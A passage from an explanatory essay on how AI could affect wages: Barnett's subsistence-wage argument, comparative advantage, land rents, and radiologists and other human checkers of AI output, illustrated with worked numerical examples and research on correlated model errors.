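The monopoly saves the replaceable workers 10 of the 25 they would otherwise lose. It costs the other workers 28, and output is lower. Taxing away the supplier's profit and handing it over wouldn't fully compensate the replaceable workers, who are 15 worse off than before AI while the profit is only 12. (Jackson and Kanik find that the profit becomes large enough once AI is about six times as productive as at the start.)

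Under either competition or monopoly, a tax on the workers who can build AI would raise enough to bring the replaceable workers back to 50. The workers who can build AI would give up 25 and keep 75 under competition, or give up 15 and keep 57 under monopoly. Workers are therefore better off overall under competition with a transfer, but without the transfer, the replaceable workers earn more under monopoly.

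## Whether wages could fall below the cost of living

Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much with compute as without it, but the proof fails if workers also need something in fixed supply, such as land. Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (January 2025) that limits on land and energy could eventually push wages below what a person needs to stay alive.

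### More workers on the same land

Barnett describes the economy with a standard equation:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Here Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, W is land, and A is the level of technology. "Land" stands for anything essential that investment can't increase. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output, but doubling only labour and capital doesn't. Firms compete for workers, so pay equals the marginal product of labour, which here is a × Y/L.

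Because AGI can do every task, each AI counts as another worker. Firms could probably add AI workers much faster than factories or railways. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If the supply of labour grows a hundredfold and everything else stays the same, the wage falls to 16% of its old level. If capital then grows a hundredfold too, the wage recovers to 100⁻⁰·¹, or about 63%. The recovery is only partial because a hundred times as many workers and machines share the same land.

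Better technology can restore the wage to its starting level if A rises by a factor of about 1.6. If labour and capital both grew by 30% a year, technology would have to improve by only about 2.7% a year to keep wages steady. Barnett thinks it could well improve faster than that for many years after AGI arrives, because AIs would also do research.

He doesn't think productivity can keep growing forever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding more AIs and capital lowers the wage, as adding people did for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution.

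When all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long because, as Smith argued, the population would shrink. AI removes that limit. An owner can profitably run another AI as long as its work earns more than its running cost, which in the long run is mostly energy. The lowest wage that can last is then the running cost of an AI. If an AI gets more done than a person with the same energy, that wage will be too low to feed a person.

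Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He allows for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to let AI make management decisions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) later attributed these odds to "economic models", but they are his guesses, and the equation contains no dates or probabilities.

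It also implies that wages would fall slowly. Suppose a worker earns 100 and needs 40 to live on. After the hundredfold growth in labour and capital, she still earns 63. Without technological progress, labour and capital would have to grow about 9,500-fold before her wage fell to 40.

### When land gets dearer

The equation has only one good, so it can't represent food becoming more expensive relative to other goods. That could happen in Barnett's bleakest scenario, where a huge population of AIs takes up land for computers and power, which raises the price of land and therefore of food.

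To see how much this matters, suppose that 4 of the 40 our worker needs is rent on the land that grows her food and holds her home. Land rent follows from the same equation as the wage:

| | At the start | 100 times the labour | 100 times the labour and capital | The same, with technology 1.6 times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 100 | 16 | 63 | 100 |
| Rent on the land she needs | 4 | 63 | 252 | 400 |
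| Other living costs | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Left over | 60 | −83 | −225 | −336 |

A worker whose pay looked comfortable now earns far less than the cost of living. Better technology restores her wage but widens her shortfall, because it also makes land more productive and therefore more expensive. In this equation, if labour increases a hundredfold, an hour's pay rents one hundredth as much land, whatever happens to technology and capital.

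She could get by if she needed less land. In the last column, she would have to manage on 16% of the land she used to need, because that is all she could afford. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, points out in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that farmers have found ways to grow food on less and less land. Natural resources are also a small part of the economy today. Mining, for example, makes up 1.2% of American output. The table therefore describes an economy very different from ours.

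Cheap goods don't automatically make land expensive, either. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy in which people divide their resources between automated goods, land and everything else. In a simple version, land rent equals the resources left after producing the automated goods. If an economy has 100 units and uses 60 to produce automated goods, rent is 40. If automation cuts this to 20, rent doubles to 80. But if people respond to low prices by buying so much that production takes 70, rent falls to 30.

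Song's model includes only people who want land for themselves. Barnett worries about AI owners who want land for production and might keep bidding for it long after consumers have all they want.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

People often answer fears about AI and jobs with the theory of comparative advantage, which explains why two sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or make 20 repairs in an hour, and a person can write one report or make one repair. A repair takes the AI as long as five reports, but takes the person only as long as one. If the person makes repairs for the AI's owner in exchange for between one and five reports each, both end up with more than they could have produced alone.

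She may still earn too little to live on. If the AI costs $2 an hour to run and its owner can always start another copy, a repair by AI costs 10 cents, and nobody will pay her more than that for an hour's work. At 2 cents a report, her 10 cents buys five reports, so she is better off than if she had written her own. But if a day's food costs $5 because land is expensive, she would have to work 50 hours to buy it.

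Many optimists accept that wages could fall below the cost of living. A reader of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, commented that comparative advantage guaranteed him work but not enough to eat, and the essay's author agreed. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI* calls demand for human labour infinite but says, "There is no requirement that it pay enough to live on."

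Trade is worthwhile only when the gains exceed the cost of arranging it. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and Alex Imas, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that future production might run thousands of times faster than human thought, with AIs communicating in forms that people can't read. Fitting a person into such a process, and waiting for her to respond, could cost more than her work saved. Trammell agreed.

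Comparative advantage guarantees that nobody has to accept less from trade than she could produce without it. How much this protects her depends on the resources she could use to produce on her own.

### An economy without machines

If machines made human work almost worthless to employers, people could stop trading with machines and trade only with one another, feeding, housing and teaching each other as they did before AI. This human-only economy is an outside option in the wage formula, so it could keep pay up even if nobody joined it, as long as employers believed that people would. The Amish and some other communities already live partly apart from the surrounding economy, and governments could set up zones where nobody may use AI.

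But people need land, energy and tools to supply one another. Suppose a farmer produces 100 baskets of goods a month on a small plot and needs 40 to live. She rents the plot for 10 baskets and keeps 90. Then the owner of an AI-run farm offers to take over the plot. The AI farm would produce only 80 baskets there, but it costs 10 to run, so its owner can pay up to 70 in rent. If the farmer has to match that, she keeps only 30 baskets, too few to live on, even though she produces more than the AI farm would. If the AI farm improves until it produces 210 baskets, its owner can pay 200, which is twice her whole harvest.

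| Most that the AI farm would pay in rent | What a tenant keeps if she matches it | What an owner gets by farming | What an owner gets by renting the plot out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 70 | 30 | 100 | 70 |
| 200 | she can't match it | 100 | 200 |

The human-only economy is a reliable outside option for people who own enough land to live on. They can farm as before, or rent out the land if that pays better. Tenants can lose this option if AI users bid up rents. Self-sufficient farmers show that people can live without machines if they have secure land, but most people today don't own a farm. Even an owner could lose her farm if she had to pay a tax based on its market value, since the tax would rise with rents.

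Energy works much like land if the supply is limited. A community that generates its own power can keep using it, whereas one that buys power has to match what a data centre would pay.

People would also have to keep choosing the human-only economy. A carpenter there depends on neighbours who buy her tables, and she loses a sale when one of them buys a cheaper machine-made table instead. The community might have to ban or tax goods from outside, as countries sometimes do to protect an industry, and its members would give up cheap medicines and other goods they badly wanted. A small community would find it hard to produce those things itself.

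### Priced out of tools

Unlike land, tools can be made in greater numbers, but that doesn't necessarily make them cheap for everybody. An investor can fund a carpenter's workbench or more AI, so if AI returns 20% a year, the carpenter has to pay 20% too. More saving doesn't lower that rate as long as extra AI keeps earning it.

*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, an essay by Trammell on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how this could lower wages. In one of its models, some capital produces goods on its own and the rest helps people work. Suppose that where people work with tools, a third of the income goes to capital. If the return on automated production rises from 5% to 20%, each worker ends up with an eighth of the tools she had before, and her wage halves, even though total capital may have grown a lot.

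If the return keeps rising, people end up working with little more than their hands. Technology can prevent this if it also improves the work people do with tools. In the example, the wage holds steady if each worker becomes twice as productive while automated production becomes four times as productive, and it rises if workers' productivity grows more than that. The outcome depends on whether inventors mostly improve tools for people or machines that work without people.

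*Four scenarios of job reducing AI* says that AI could use land, tractors and seeds better than the best human, which would leave people with work that takes a lot of labour and little equipment. Such jobs exist, but few of them pay well today.

### Why wages could rise instead

Trammell's essay also gives the case for higher wages. He argues that full automation would almost certainly raise output a lot and lower the labour share a lot. The average wage is output times the labour share, divided by the number of workers, so it could rise or fall. If the electricity that runs a robot can produce a lot of valuable goods, power-plant owners will charge a lot for it, and the robot won't be cheap to use. People who think a worker can't earn a decent wage next to a robot that runs on a few cents of electricity often overlook this.

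The argument depends mostly on two questions. The first is whether doubling labour and capital doubles output, or whether limited land and energy keep the increase smaller. The second is whether machines are perfect substitutes for people or still make them somewhat more productive. The table applies three of his equations to an economy with 100 workers in which capital grows from 100 to 10,000 units, with technology held constant for simplicity.

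| Output | What the equation assumes | Change in the wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (√K + √L)² | Machines can replace people but also help them, and land is no obstacle | 5.5 times as high | from 50% to 9% |
| K + L | Machines are perfect substitutes, and land is no obstacle | none | from 50% to 1% |
| √(K + L) | Machines are perfect substitutes, and land limits output | down 86% | from 25% to 0.5% |

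Workers' share of income collapses in all three cases, but their pay falls only in the last. Barnett commented that these were almost exactly the conditions he had set out. He and Trammell seem to differ mainly in emphasis. Barnett thinks limits on land and energy will matter eventually because technology can't improve forever. Trammell took no position on how likely low wages were, but he thinks land is a weak constraint as long as the economy isn't too different from today's. He said he might be the more pessimistic of the two, because AI could draw capital away from the tools people use.

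Trammell also disputes Korinek and Suh's estimate that full automation would leave wages about 64% lower. He says the figure depends on which number in the equation one holds fixed while machines become perfect substitutes for workers, and that Korinek agreed they had no particular reason for their choice. Other equally reasonable choices could give almost any answer.

Other work supports the view that capital could keep pay up. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) finds that in a competitive economy where land is not a constraint, the highest possible wage depends on capital per worker. It estimates that more automation would now raise average pay while lowering the labour share, although pay might fall in some sectors. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labour income can persist even as nearly all tasks are automated, if technology makes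 people productive enough or capital grows enough. Neither result rules out Barnett's scenario, since he expects land to become a constraint and technology to slow down.

The standard warning is that engines replaced horses at nearly everything, and many horses were no longer worth their feed. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, whereas AI is much further ahead of people in some tasks than in others. Unlike horses, people can also use new technology and own machines. These differences are real, but uneven advantages alone don't keep wages rising. In Restrepo's model, AI's advantage also varies by task, and wages still stop growing once there is enough compute.

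Wages have risen enormously over two centuries of automation, as people moved to tasks that machines couldn't do, which were always plentiful. This record supports the optimists, but Korinek points out in a talk, *The economics of transformative AI*, that it comes from a time when human labour was the bottleneck and is not an economic law. An older paper, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, describes how computers could at first make workers more valuable and later replace them.

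### Customers who want a person

An AI that does the work equally well may still not be a perfect substitute if buyers care who does it. Imas told Patel about an experiment in which people paid real money for art prints. They valued a unique print much more if a person had made it. When they learned there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print dropped a lot, while the price of the AI-made one didn't change. Imas thinks a doctor who delivers a diagnosis and offers support could keep some of this value after AI has taken over the rest of the job.

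If machines make goods abundant, people may spend most of their extra money on the few things that only other people can provide. Someone who already has all the appliances they can use would rather have a concert ticket than another appliance, even if they like concerts only a little. Wages could then grow with the economy, and labour's share of income might even rise.

Trammell doubts it, partly because inventors keep finding new things for people to buy. Original Coca-Cola had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than 20% today. It still tastes the same, and its maker can choose how much to sell, but drinkers now have many alternatives. Trammell expects something similar to happen to human performances when AI can design new entertainment.

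Time is another limit, because listening to a musician takes an evening. If a machine offers a much better evening, some people won't listen to her even for free. Her pay could then fall to nothing even though no machine has copied what she does. A few stars might still earn fortunes, but that wouldn't help most workers. Nobody knows how strongly people will prefer human work once machines are cheaper and better, and one experiment with art prints isn't enough to predict it.

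### Income that doesn't come from work

Barnett expects that people could live well on investments, government support or charity even if nobody could live on a wage. The land example supports this. When labour and capital are both a hundred times larger, the worker's wage is 225 below the cost of living. But output per person has risen from 167 to about 10,500, so about 2% of output would cover the shortfall for everyone.

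Owning land could be enough to keep workers able to meet their living costs. If our worker owned the land she needed, she would pay no rent, and her wage of 63 would cover her other costs of 36. Rents have risen beyond what a tenant on that wage can afford, but if everyone owned an equal share of all land, each person would receive about 1,050 in rent, several times the cost of living.

Song's model gives a less extreme example that also depends on ownership. If people split their spending evenly between land and other non-automated goods, someone with an average share of the land and almost no other wealth can still afford half the average amount of land, while someone with neither land nor other wealth can afford almost no land.

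Such income also affects which jobs people will accept. A worker loses unemployment benefit when she takes a job, but she keeps dividends or a universal payment. That income doesn't change how much a job would add to her budget, but if it covers her living costs, she can turn down unpleasant work at 2 an hour and spend the day with her children.

A worker who can refuse low pay may still not get a better offer. If a machine does the same work for 2 an hour, the employer will use the machine. Refusing helps more where customers want a person to do the work. If nurses and musicians can afford to turn down low pay, fewer of them will accept it, and people who want a human nurse or musician will have to offer more.

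Workers could also lose some political influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that the economy serves consumers because they have money to spend, and most have it because they can do useful work. If AI does the work, that money no longer goes mainly to them. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that powerful people would then have less reason to care about everyone else. A government funded by taxes on data centres instead of wages doesn't need its citizens to work.

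Imas therefore worries about relying on a monthly cheque, because whoever wins the next election could stop it. He sees an advantage in giving people company shares, which they would own like any other shareholder. But it is hard to choose the companies, since today's AI leaders may not end up with the profits. Trammell suggested that a government could raise a broad tax, buy shares with the money and hand them out. In his essay's comments, he also guessed that full automation might lead to much more redistribution, because governments would no longer have to worry about high taxes discouraging work.

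Shares and land are safer than a cheque only while governments respect property rights. Barnett warns that people could eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Today someone who loses her savings can usually get a job and start again, but she couldn't recover this way if wages were below the cost of living.

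## Radiologists and others who check the work of AI

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. AI now reads many scans as well as a radiologist, but American radiologists earn more than ever.

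Many other jobs may come to resemble those of radiologists, with AI doing most of the work and a person checking the result and taking responsibility for it. Even if AI makes these people essential, their pay may be low, as it was for the water technician, who was also essential.

### What became of radiologists

The economist Gans, who heard Hinton's remark in person, separates its prediction from its advice. The prediction has proved fairly accurate. Knowable Magazine reported in 2026 that AI matches or exceeds radiologists' performance. Hinton has since said he was talking only about analysing images.

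The advice was poor. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa) gives an earlier average of $520,000, 48% above the 2015 figure. But American prices rose by about a third over the same period, so real pay rose by only about 10%.

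Demand for scans has grown faster than the number of people who can read them. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population is ageing and AI tools have made scans cheaper and faster. Demand also grew when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Hospitals didn't lay off radiologists, Mousa writes, because doctors who got results sooner ordered more scans. Americans' use of imaging rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

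Almost anyone could take up hand-loom weaving, but a radiologist needs a medical degree and then five or six years of specialist training. American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, only 4% more than the year before. In May 2026, about a fifth of the 7,469 radiology jobs on offer had been open for more than 60 days.

### Why hospitals kept hiring people

This demand wouldn't have helped radiologists if hospitals could have met it with software, as mill owners met the demand for cloth with power looms. American rules mostly prevent that, because Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that let software do the final read would lose the fee, so even free and flawless software wouldn't lower the ceiling on a radiologist's pay.

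The Food and Drug Administration also demands much more of software that works without a doctor. The maker of an assistive tool has to show that the tool performs as well as products already on sale. An autonomous tool must also detect and reject scans it can't handle, such as blurry ones.

Malpractice insurers often won't cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. A faulty program can harm thousands of patients before anybody notices, while a careless radiologist harms a few at a time. Adding more patients doesn't spread the risk if the same program reads all their scans, just as insuring more people in a town doesn't spread the risk if they all depend on one plant. A software maker can take on the risk itself. The company behind IDx-DR, a program that checks for eye disease in people with diabetes, promises to cover clinics for the program's errors if they follow the instructions.

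Reading scans is also only part of the job. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time on it, and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI halved their reading time, it would free only 18% of their time, which growing caseloads could soon fill. But one of Mousa's readers objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read. AI could take over far more of those radiologists' work.

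Software has also tended to do worse in hospitals than in tests. By 2010 American clinics were using early software to help read about 74% of mammograms, the X-rays that screen for breast cancer. One large study found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. More recent models can be up to 20 percentage points less accurate on scans from an unfamiliar hospital. This obstacle should shrink as AI improves, but the legal ones will remain until the rules change.

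### The second reader

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, so the second already works as a checker. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI made most of those second reads unnecessary. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned the women to ordinary double reading or to screening in which AI first sorted the scans by risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones.

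Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Doctors also diagnosed fewer cancers between screenings in the AI group, 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, though this could be due to chance. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), an earlier analysis of the trial found that AI reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, which means that nearly nine scans in ten needed only one radiologist.

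Gommers said the trial doesn't support replacing radiologists, because at least one still read every scan. Other researchers have tested whether AI can read some scans without a radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes a trial in which AI alone was no worse than two radiologists at finding cancer, within the margin the researchers had set. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* covers a study of 31,301 women that tested a method in which no radiologist read the scans AI rated low-risk.

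In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara got European clearance for its software to report clearly normal mammograms by itself in ordinary screening, while at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The software was already allowed to act as an independent second reader. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that the company's main study tested a different way of using the software. Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, but the software won't be sure about all of them. According to MedTech Dive, the rollout will also depend on each country's guidelines.

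The table shows how much reading each arrangement leaves for radiologists. The 60% in the last row is an assumption.

| Arrangement | Reads by radiologists per 1,000 mammograms |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 2,000 |
| AI decides which scans need two readers, as in Sweden | about 1,120 |
| AI replaces the second reader | 1,000 |
| AI reports 60% alone and one radiologist reads the rest | 400 |

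In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a similar saving would require removing that radiologist.

Radiologists could lose income even if they keep their jobs. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026), the physician Wendie Berg suggests that this could happen because breast radiologists' pay now depends mainly on how many scans they read. For example, a radiologist might earn 10 per mammogram, and out of every 100, 90 might be easy and take a minute each, while the other ten take six minutes each. She reads all 100 in two and a half hours and earns 400 an hour. If AI takes the easy ones, she reads ten an hour and earns 100 an hour. Accounting clerks earned more after computers took over the simple parts of their job, but radiologists on a fixed fee per scan would earn less until someone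 renegotiated the fee.

### Cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking to become scarce throughout the economy. Automating a task keeps getting cheaper as compute and accumulated knowledge grow, but checking the result stays expensive because it takes a person's time and some mistakes take a long time to appear. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

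If AI drafts a contract for $10 and a lawyer checks it for $20, the total cost is $30. When the AI's price falls to $1, the total falls to $21, and checking goes from two-thirds of the cost to 95%. Further cuts in the AI's price would barely lower the total. But if clients respond to the lower price by ordering more contracts, they will need more lawyers to check them.

Catalini and colleagues think this explains why AI caught on first for chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can check in seconds. They expect income to move towards people who can check AI's work and accept responsibility for it. They also expect pay for work with easily measured results to fall towards the cost of compute, however difficult the work is.

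They also expect the supply of checkers to shrink. Juniors learn by doing routine work, so if AI takes it over, fewer of them will become experts. Meanwhile, experts turn their knowledge into training data for their own replacements, as some specialists working for AI companies may be doing.

Radiology shows little sign of this yet, given its record number of training places. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, argues that AI may be closing off entry to the occupation, but his figures concern the technologists who operate the scanners. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than expected for its size, and their median pay is about $142,000. These figures are better evidence of demand for scans than of a blocked career path. The quality of training may be a bigger problem than the number of places. Kay Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists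 in the Age of AI*, warns that doctors can't safely hand a task to AI unless they understand the task well enough to notice mistakes.

### When AI needs a person

Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on transformative AI, argues that pay depends on whether AI is autonomous, meaning that it can finish a job without any human involvement. In his model, work consists of problems, and each is worth 1 if someone solves it. People differ in what share of the problems they can solve, and AI can solve a certain share too. Income goes to whatever is scarce:

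| Situation | What is scarce | Who earns the income |
|---|---|---|
| More problems than compute can handle | Compute | Owners of compute, and people whose work saves compute |
| Plenty of compute, and AI is autonomous | Problems | Mostly whoever controls access to the problems, plus people who know more than AI |
| Plenty of compute, but every problem needs a person | People's time | People |

Garicano uses radiology to illustrate the importance of autonomy, because liability and the variety of real cases keep a person involved in every scan. In the last row, workers get all the income, but the differences between their wages shrink. As a rough illustration, suppose AI can solve 80% of problems, a beginner 30% and an expert 90%. With free help from AI, the beginner solves about 80% and the expert still solves 90%, so the expert goes from being worth three times as much as the beginner to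 being worth only an eighth more.

A rule that a person must check AI's work protects experts' pay only if that person has to be an expert. Medicare requires a licensed physician, which excludes most potential competitors. If a nurse could sign off instead, radiologists' pay would probably fall, even though every scan would still need a human.

Garicano also considers what happens if firms can create new work for autonomous AI. Turning a vague need into a task AI can do costs something, partly because someone has to check the result. If AI's work on a task is worth 0.8 on average and the task costs 0.5 to set up, firms keep adding tasks until compute becomes scarce again, at a price of 0.3. People then earn wages because they save compute. If setting up a task costs 0.9, firms add none, and people who know less than the AI lose their jobs once compute is plentiful. So expensive checking,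 which Catalini and colleagues expect to raise checkers' incomes, could also leave less-skilled workers without work.

### Scarce checkers can still earn little

Some people who check AI's work already earn very little, including raters who were offered $16 an hour to judge its output. A checker's pay depends mostly on how few other people can do the same check or are legally allowed to.

A sensible buyer also won't pay more for a check than it saves. That amount is:

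v = e × s × D

Here e is the share of AI's results that contain a serious error, s is the share of those errors that the checker catches, and D is what an error costs the buyer. If 1% of AI-written contracts contain an error that costs the client 1,000, and a lawyer catches 80% of them, each check is worth 8. A client who would have to pay 20 for a check will take the risk instead. If better AI lowers the error rate to 0.1%, each check is worth only 0.80. The number of contracts would then have to grow tenfold to keep the total value of checking the same.

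Buyers also skip checks when someone else pays for the damage. If a firm bears only a quarter of the harm from each error, D falls from 1,000 to 250, and a check worth 8 is worth only 2 to the firm. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use a lot of unchecked AI for this reason. They recommend liability rules that make firms pay for the harm they cause, which would also raise the most that firms would pay checkers.

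Checking mammograms for rare AI errors can be expensive. In Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*, hospital chief David Lubarsky says that for women who aren't at high risk, his AI system's negative results are wrong about three times in 10,000. Suppose a radiologist earning $571,000 for a 2,000-hour year spends two minutes on each of those results. Checking all 10,000 would cost about $95,000, or $32,000 per missed cancer if she finds all three. She will probably find fewer, because a cancer that AI missed may be hard to see. A hospital might still pay for the checks, since a missed cancer can cost it far more in damages.

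Relying on AI can make a checker less careful, which lowers s. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Many of those using prompts seemed to take a missing prompt as a sign that the film was clean. The Swedish trial got better results with AI than without it, so this effect isn't inevitable.

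High pay gives buyers another reason to do without a checker. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals took on the regulatory challenge. He wants AI to do the first read of breast scans and radiologists to check only the abnormal ones, which he says could save a lot of money. The San Diego radiologist Mohammed Suhail replied that reads by AI alone would immediately harm and kill patients.

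Weavers' high pay helped make the power loom profitable in much the same way. Radiologists have legal protection that weavers lacked, since no law required a person at the loom, but every rise in radiologists' pay increases what hospitals would save by getting the rules changed. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that fear of AI might put medical students off the field. That could leave fewer radiologists, raise their pay and give hospitals a stronger reason to automate.

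### Models that make the same mistakes

Another AI system could be the cheapest checker, but only if it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models make different mistakes, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. One had 71 models answering 14,042 questions, and the other had 349 models answering 12,032. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

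In the first collection, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. In the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and another from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When a model graded weaker models, it overestimated their accuracy because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

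Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can fool people too. The models are also no longer current. The 60% applies only when both models are wrong, so a buyer who wants a backup still needs to know how often the second model fails when the first one does.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 results, and an equally accurate model checks it by answering the same questions. The second model misses an error if it gives the same wrong answer. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the second gets 100 of those 1,000 questions wrong and picks the same wrong answer about a third of the time, so it misses 33 errors. If it instead gets 500 of them wrong and picks the same wrong answer 60% of the time, it misses 300. The table adds a person who checks all 10,000 results and catches 80% of the remaining errors, each of which costs the buyer 500.

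| Models' mistakes | Errors that escape both models | Errors the person catches | Value of each human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 33 | 27 | about 1.30 |
| Related | 300 | 240 | 12 |

Because the models share blind spots, a human check is about nine times as valuable. The checker doesn't need to be more accurate than the models, because her value comes from making different mistakes.

Individual human checkers are unlikely to earn a lasting premium if many people can do the check. Buyers can also use other independent checks, such as a laboratory test or an AI system trained on different data. A person who sees the AI's answer first may repeat its mistake. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, and a buyer who doesn't notice the shared errors won't pay anyone to find them. The premium should last longest where few people are qualified and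 the law or an insurer requires an independent human check.

People can also act as a backup when an AI system fails. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* describes software that monitors its own performance and returns a clinic to full reading by radiologists if something looks wrong. Going from 400 reads per 1,000 mammograms back to 2,000, the figures in the earlier table, would take five times as much of the radiologists' time. If one fault affected many clinics at once, the available radiologists could demand very high pay. But like the technician on call, spare radiologists would be worth little to a clinic on ordinary days, so somebody would have to pay for them or require clinics to keep them.

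Similar models can also weaken workers' bargaining position by making employers reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of this overlap is reasonable, because a strong applicant appeals to every employer. But someone whom the models wrongly rate as weak has far fewer real alternatives than there are employers.

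### When customers want a human

Customers may want a person even if AI never makes a mistake. Reincke said that a computer can't hold a crying patient's hand. But a nurse can do that, and nurses earn much less than radiologists.

Alex Imas's experiment with art prints suggests when a preference for people leads to high pay. Buyers valued a human-made print much less once they knew there were copies, so they seem to have wanted something nobody else could have, not just something made by a person. Services may work similarly, because a provider has less bargaining power with customers who would accept any human than with customers who want that particular provider.

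For example, suppose a patient would pay 50 more to talk through a diagnosis for an hour with a person than with a machine. If any of a hundred trained people would do, and each could earn 20 elsewhere, competition keeps their pay near 20. Now suppose the patient would pay 50 more for the doctor who has treated her for ten years, but only 15 more for a stranger. A stranger who charges 20 isn't worth it, so the doctor competes only with the machine and can charge up to 50. If the patient and doctor split the surplus over the 20 the doctor could earn elsewhere, the doctor earns 35.

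Most providers are probably somewhere in between. A therapist or a child's music teacher becomes harder to replace as she gets to know the people she works with. A newcomer doesn't have that advantage, and if AI replaces many other jobs at once, she will compete with everyone else looking for work that customers want a human to do.

Many people also enjoy this kind of work. Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs, in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), argue that people with enough income from other sources could still choose to work for structure and meaning. Someone who loves singing might then perform for very little, which would make it harder for other singers to earn a living. Income that doesn't depend on work could therefore lower pay for work that people would do for free, even if it raises pay for night shifts in a nursing home.
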